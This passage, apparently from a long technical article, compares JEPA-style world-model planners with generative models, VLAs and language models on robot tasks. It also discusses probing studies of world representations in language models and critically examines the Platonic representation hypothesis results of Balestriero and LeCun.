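Song and colleagues also compared planning with a JEPA-style model and a generative one, RAEv2, in what they believe is the first such comparison under matched conditions. Both models used the same image encoder and training data, had about 0.8 billion parameters and received actions described in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". Each trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs.

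LaLa-World reached a success rate of 59.4%, compared with 48.0% for RAEv2 at its best. It matched in two hours what RAEv2 achieved in twelve. RAEv2 builds each prediction by removing noise in steps, and with five steps it took 13.9 times as long to plan as LaLa-World. With one step it took 2.9 times as long and planned less well. More steps might have improved its planning further, but the team estimated that testing it with 50 steps would take 25 days.

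This is stronger evidence than the Cosmos comparison, but it doesn't test pixels against summaries, because RAEv2 and LaLa-World use the same encoder and so produce the same kind of summaries. In this test, a single direct prediction was more useful for planning than a gradual one. Nearly all the tasks were simulated. On recordings of a real robot, LaLa-World chose actions about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC (a score of 40.2 against 42.9).

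LaLa-World's predictor is also a language model. The team started from Qwen3.5-0.8B and trained it to output summaries of future images. So the most successful planner in the table above searches over actions as LeCun recommends, but it starts from weights trained on text.

### Robot controllers built on language models

The strongest current rivals to energy-based world models in robotics are VLAs built on a large vision-language model. *La-JEPA* (2026) notes that their size makes them compute-intensive to run. They were also trained on far more robot demonstrations than Octo was.

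In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) built a planner similar to V-JEPA 2-AC, with up to 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They tested it on three tasks with a real arm, using two cameras and one picture of the finished task, and ran two VLAs, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, on the same tasks.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
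|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The VLAs won clearly on pick-and-place, the hardest task, and lost on the two easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suggest this is because the VLAs' training data is mostly pick-and-place demonstrations and rarely includes words like "lift". They treat the VLA scores as context, not a like-for-like comparison, because the goals and training differed. Still, a controller that has seen many demonstrations of a task can beat a planner that must work out the task from a picture, though the planner is less affected by how often a task appeared in training.

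Other researchers use world models to train a controller that acts without search. Song and colleagues turned LaLa-World into LaLa-Policy, which predicts actions directly. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, LaLa-Policy succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.3% for Cosmos Policy, which starts from a video generator, and 96.9% for π₀.₅. On RoboCasa, a harder benchmark set in kitchens, they scored 57.3%, 56.0% and 54.5% respectively. LaLa-Policy ran up to 5.5 times faster than Cosmos Policy, but the differences in success are small, and starting from random weights still gave 94.1% on LIBERO. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a similar system, Fast-WAM, that learns from future video during training but doesn't generate any when it acts. These results support prediction as a training method but don't test energy minimisation, because the finished controllers don't search.

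The two approaches also work together. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a VLA propose eight sequences of actions at each step and a JEPA-style world model choose the one whose predicted result came closest to a target. Success on 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On variants of familiar tasks, it rose from 25% to 49%. With new kinds of objects and movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because none of the eight proposals was good. Adding an energy function to a language model works the same way and has the same limit, since the energy function can only choose among the answers the language model proposes.

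### Errors compound in world models too

A JEPA planner uses its own predictions as input for later ones, so its errors can build up as a language model's can. Assran and colleagues list this as a limitation of V-JEPA 2-AC. They also note that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, just as the number of possible texts grows with length.

Like a language model, a predictor trained only on real summaries suffers from exposure bias when it has to continue from its own. Zholus and colleagues therefore use a remedy also known from language models and train RoboJEPA on its own predictions as well. When they trained on only two such steps, larger models did not reliably plan better, and on a task with an obstacle a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. With ten steps and sharper images in the last phase of training, prediction errors fell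 and success on the obstacle task rose steadily with compute. Some of the gain may be due to the images, because both changes came together. Alrasheed and colleagues found that training on five steps instead of one helped, but twenty added nothing further.

Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how much observing the scene helps a planner. They gave the planner a picture of the finished task and had it predict either five or thirty steps ahead. It either planned every action from its first observation or observed the scene again after each action.

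| | Imagines 5 steps | Imagines 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks again | 23% | 36% |
| Looks after every action | 30% | 52% |

The gain from looking again comes from regular feedback and not from the energy, and language-model agents get such feedback too.

RoboJEPA's errors shrink predictably with scale. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. Nobody has yet made that check for the Energy-Based Transformer on text. But the curve is flattening because RoboJEPA has learned nearly all it can from its data, and larger models will probably need more varied recordings.

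### When the goal is too far away

The planners' main problem is that the energy is a useful guide only when the goal is near, and better prediction would not solve it. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far away a goal can be before the energy stops distinguishing an expert's actions from random ones. When the planner imagined five steps ahead, the limit was five to ten steps, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the limit.

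A further test replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. With goals five steps away, the planner succeeded 92% of the time. With goals twenty steps away and the same five-step plans, it succeeded 41% of the time, almost the same as the learned model's 40%. The failures on distant goals therefore come from the energy, which measures distance to the goal. That distance is a poor guide when the robot first has to move away from the goal, for example to get its gripper behind an object before pushing. The smaller RoboJEPA models failed in this way on the obstacle task, where the arm got stuck on the wrong side of a kitchen appliance.

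Having the model predict all the way to the goal helps, but takes more computation. Intermediate goals help most. When Alrasheed and colleagues supplied pictures from an expert's run as goals, each five steps ahead, success rose from 30% to 76%. A robot in practice would not have these pictures. LeCun's 2022 design has two parts meant to help with distant goals, a critic that learns to predict future cost and a module that sets subgoals. V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA have neither, so these experiments test only part of what he proposed.

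### Planners against language-model agents

A direct test of LeCun's complaint about AI agents would give a JEPA planner and a language-model agent the same physical task, with the same cameras, goal and time. Few studies come close to this. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) contain language models, but the ones in these tests turn images straight into movements without first reasoning in text about what to do.

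The planners usually need a picture of the goal. To make one for RoboJEPA, the team ran the arm through a fixed movement and placed the object by hand, so they had to stage the end of the task before the robot could attempt it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) removes this requirement with LAGO, a world model that turns a written instruction into a target summary. Planning towards that target worked better than planning with vision-language models used to judge progress, even when the planner using those models had a perfect simulator. This is useful evidence against using language models to judge a scene, but it doesn't show how well one would do if it wrote the plan itself.

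## Do language models have a world model?

The robot planners in the previous section all contain a network trained to predict the next state of a scene from the current state and an action. Language models have no such purpose-built network, so if one has a world model, it formed as a by-product of learning to predict text.

People mean different things when they say that a language model has a world model. In the weakest sense, the model keeps an internal record of the situation it is reading about, such as where the pieces stand in a board game. LeCun means something stronger, the ability to predict the results of an action. In the most demanding sense, a world model is an understanding of physical scenes, of the kind a person uses to load a dishwasher. A model could easily have one of these abilities without the others.

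### Reading a game board out of a network

Researchers usually look for an internal record by probing. They run a network on many texts, save its activations, and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the situation from those activations. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain that fact.

The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a GPT-style model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained 64 probes, each of which classified one square as black, white or empty. Two-layer probes predicted the board very accurately, but simpler linear probes did poorly.

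Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model predicts both players' moves, and it records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to whoever moves next. A linear probe can read those labels well by the fourth layer. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe must combine the label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

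A probe might find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, both teams edited the activations so that they described a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support for the hypothesis with seven kinds of model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Language models trained on ordinary text also contain similar representations. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a study in which linear probes read geographic location and calendar time from Llama 2.

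### The Manhattan taxi test

A model can make legal moves without knowing much about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

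They proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations for two routes that have reached the same corner and are headed for the same destination. The distinction test checks whether it accepts different continuations for routes that have reached different corners. The researchers applied both tests to transformers trained from scratch on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using shortest routes, near-shortest routes or random wanderings. For the last column, they replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the model rated least likely.

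| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current corner | Compression score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Near-shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time without detours, which makes its collapse with them striking. The random-route model held up much better, but only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers changed three turns in four. The map they reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Language models of that time had similar trouble. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people, but its compression score was 21%, so it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible.

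In 2025, Vafa and others ran a related test on planetary orbits. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a transformer predicted the motion very accurately, but its internal representations did not come to include gravitational forces, even after training on 20 billion tokens. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of orbits, while Newton's law explains them by a force that also makes apples fall. A model that has learned only Kepler's laws can predict where Mars will be next month, but not how Mars would move if the sun lost half its mass.

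*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) warns that testing a model by adapting it to a new task can corrupt the physics it had already learned. It also summarises the argument that transformers lack the built-in constraints that would favour learning forces over curve-fitting. If that argument is right, the orbit result reflects the transformer's design more than next-token prediction.

### A good map and a poor sense of place

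Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route taxi model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. The model also uses the map. When they changed the taxi's recorded position to a different corner next to the goal, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new corner. They also found a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi stayed on legal streets but had great difficulty reaching distant goals.

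The model makes illegal turns mainly because it misidentifies the taxi's position. It stores about 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model proposes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. The signal is weakest when a ride is long and the goal is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in training-like rides and 5.4% in the test.

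Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on rides with detours from 63% to 72%. This supports the diagnosis, although more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. In all 146 pairs of routes examined from the compression test, the activations encoded the correct shared corner, including the 94 pairs on which the model failed the test.

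So the 2024 study was wrong to conclude that this model had no proper map, but right that people shouldn't rely on it for directions, because it sometimes misreads the map it has.

Large language models show a similar gap between storing information and using it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues defined new patterns in the prompt and tested whether models could apply them (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026). Open models often encoded the new pattern internally but struggled to use it, and even the best commercial reasoning models were unreliable. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples can help.

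### Predicting the result of an action

The taxi model also comes close to having a world model in LeCun's sense. Beckmann and colleagues inserted one intersection into the activations, gave the model a turn direction, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The intersection with the most growth was the correct next one for 77% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93%.

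General-purpose language models can make such predictions in words. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) describes two systems that use these predictions for planning. In Reasoning via Planning (RAP), one language model both proposes steps and predicts the state each would lead to, while a search program explores the resulting tree. In WebDreamer, a language model describes what would happen after each possible click on a web page before the agent chooses one. The agent could foresee, for example, that pressing "Remove" will delete the whole basket. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only react to the current page.

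LeCun complains that almost no agents predict the outcomes of their actions. That may be true of the agents that companies sell, but WebDreamer shows that a developer can make an existing language model predict outcomes without an energy function or a new architecture.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), next-token prediction may give a language model some implicit knowledge of how the world works, but developers can improve its predictions by also training it on records of actions and their results. Reinforcement World Model Learning uses reinforcement learning to make predictions of how actions change an environment more accurate. WorldLLM instead writes hypotheses about an environment in plain language and tests them against experience, so a person can read them. That would be hard to do with a JEPA, whose predictions are lists of numbers.

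A simulation in words leaves out whatever the description omits. A long simulation also builds on its own earlier predictions, so its errors can accumulate, as they can in a JEPA planner.

### Physical scenes

LeCun's main argument now concerns physical understanding. The Decoder reports that in his debate with Adam Brown, he said children learn about gravity and object permanence (the fact that hidden things still exist) within months, while nobody has a robot that can clear a dinner table. The lack of such a robot is weak evidence against language models in particular, because the JEPA planners in the previous section are also far from being able to clear a table.

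A closer comparison is with multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a summary of a text about an image, and trained a standard model under matched conditions to predict the text's tokens. The summary-predicting model was consistently better at captioning and classifying images without task-specific training, and it had about half as many trainable parameters. On video, it can write text only when its predicted summary changes, which cut the number of decoding operations by a factor of about 2.85 with similar caption quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (*VL-JEPA*, 2025).

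With 1.6 billion parameters, VL-JEPA performed about as well as InstructBLIP and QwenVL, two multimodal language models from 2023, on four sets of questions about pictures. The questions cover how objects in a picture relate, how many there are, and whether a given object is there. The results support predicting summaries as a way to learn what a scene contains, but the questions don't test physics, such as what will happen to a stack of books if someone pulls out the bottom one.

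### A small text model that agrees with vision models

The claim that Cadot reported, that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, comes from Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. The hypothesis in the title, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. Balestriero and LeCun measured this convergence, or alignment, as follows:

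1. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a text model did the same for each caption.
3. For each image, they found the ten nearest other images, and for its caption, the ten nearest other captions.
4. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common.

If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. The table shows alignment with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text.

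| Text model | Parameters | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Same network, next-token prediction | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Same network, JEPA trained on two masked copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The top model's lead held with other vision models and on a second, larger set of images.

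### What the theorem proves

The theorem explains why the choice of training pairs matters. Training pulls the two members of a positive pair together, and a good pair is two observations of the same scene, such as two people's captions for one photograph. Write z for a state of the world, g(z) for the photograph or sentence that shows it, and f for the encoder. Training minimises

average of ℓ(f(g(z)), f(g(z′))) + Ω(f)

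over positive pairs (z, z′), where ℓ measures the distance between two summaries and Ω penalises collapse. If every state has its own photograph and its own sentence, one can replace f(g(z)) with a single function h(z), and the medium drops out of the formula. An image encoder and a text encoder with the same positive pairs are then solving the same problem, and they reach the same solution up to a rotation, because turning the whole cloud of summaries changes neither the distances nor the spread.

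For example, a text encoder might put a dog on a beach at (1, 0) and a bus in a street at (0, 1), while an image encoder puts them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Rotating the text encoder's points 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the image encoder's points.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the world has finitely many states, every caption identifies its state completely, training finds the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from rotation. It also assumes that the photographs are paired in the same way as the captions. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets these conditions exactly. They also exclude JEPAs with a learned predictor that takes actions as input, the kind robots use for planning.

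Balestriero and LeCun then apply the idea to language models by splitting the next-token loss into two terms. One pulls the representation of a text towards the token that follows it, and the other, the logarithm of the partition function, prevents collapse. In this view, next-token prediction is a JEPA whose positive pairs come from a single document, so they share its author's wording and style as well as its subject. The split is exact, but Balestriero and LeCun treat the conclusion that next-token prediction harms alignment as a prediction to test.

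Their tests support this claim. Using photographs with five captions each, they estimated how much of a text model's representation depends on the scene and how much on the wording. The scene accounted for 80% of the representation in the JEPA trained on different captions and 61% in the next-token model. Showing the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in a row barely helped, so the model made little use of the extra information.

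### How far alignment measures ability

The "42 times" in the paper's abstract is probably too high. The JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the score that the next-token model had after 900 million, but the researchers didn't score any earlier checkpoint of the next-token model, which may have reached that score sooner. Each JEPA sample also contains three texts, so the ratio in tokens is 14.

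The training texts are a bigger qualification. The JEPA never processed an image, but most of its training text came from a captioning program that did. Each image came with one caption from the web and two descriptions by that program. In a smaller test where a text-only program wrote the second description, alignment fell from 0.107 to 0.060, hardly better than the 0.055 from masked copies of the web caption. In another, which used only the two machine-written descriptions, pairing them scored 0.096 and masked copies scored 0.092. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore seems to come from pairing a web caption with a description written from the image. The evidence for the method is better on retrieving the right caption for a photograph, where the pairs helped even without the web captions (38.6% against 32.5%).

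Balestriero and LeCun also chose one training setting after seeing benchmark results. A run with twice the weight on the collapse penalty scored 0.121, below both large language models, but the average of all four runs, 0.168, is still higher than both.

The alignment score measures whether a text model groups captions as a vision model groups images, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of ability. The winning JEPA can't write a sentence, and the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 score 0.125 and 0.128, although the larger one is far more capable. The language models in the comparison date from 2024 and learned from general text, while the JEPA specialised in descriptions of images, the same kind of text the benchmark contains. Kona had a similar advantage over the chatbots at Sudoku.

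Alignment can also favor discarding information that a robot needs. In this theory, a camera's viewpoint is a nuisance because no caption determines it, but Balestriero and LeCun note that a world model acting through a camera has to track the viewpoint.

Good alignment helps match photographs to captions. With a single rotation fitted on 30,000 image–caption pairs, the text JEPA ranked the right caption first for 47.8% of 1,000 photographs, against 33.5% for the next-token version and 48.9% for CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs. Language models may also be converging with one another without JEPAs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which a rotation and scaling were enough to translate between language models' internal representations. Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though,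 since models that learn from similar text may share its mistakes.

### Next-token training or the data?

Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi models that differ in either their training objective or their data, which helps to separate the effects of the two. The last row adds an objective that Jayden Teoh and colleagues proposed, in which the model also predicts its own next internal state.

| Training routes | Objective | Size | Corners readable | Streets readable | Success with detours |
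|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-shortest | Next token | Large | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random | Next token | Large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random | Next token | Small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random | Next token and next state | Small | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

Changing the routes made far more difference than changing the objective. The random routes contained about 2.8 times as many tokens, but they also took taxis to places where an efficient driver would never go. In Othello, too, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games failed their tests and broke down after unexpected moves, while one trained on synthetic games did well. Expert behaviour is poor training data for learning how a world works because it leaves out the situations experts avoid, just as recordings of good drivers don't teach a car to steer back onto the road.

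The objective still mattered, since predicting the next state made the streets easier to read from the model and roughly halved how often it lost track of its position. The effect was larger in the caption study. There, a 109-million-parameter next-token model trained on descriptions of images reached about the same alignment as a Qwen2.5 model 14 times its size, and switching to a JEPA objective on the same texts raised the score from 0.111 to 0.184. But JEPA training requires knowing which texts describe the same scene, and ordinary web text doesn't include that information.

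Developers can combine the two objectives. The taxi model was trained to predict a learned summary of the next state, which is close to what a JEPA does, and it still generates its route one turn at a time.
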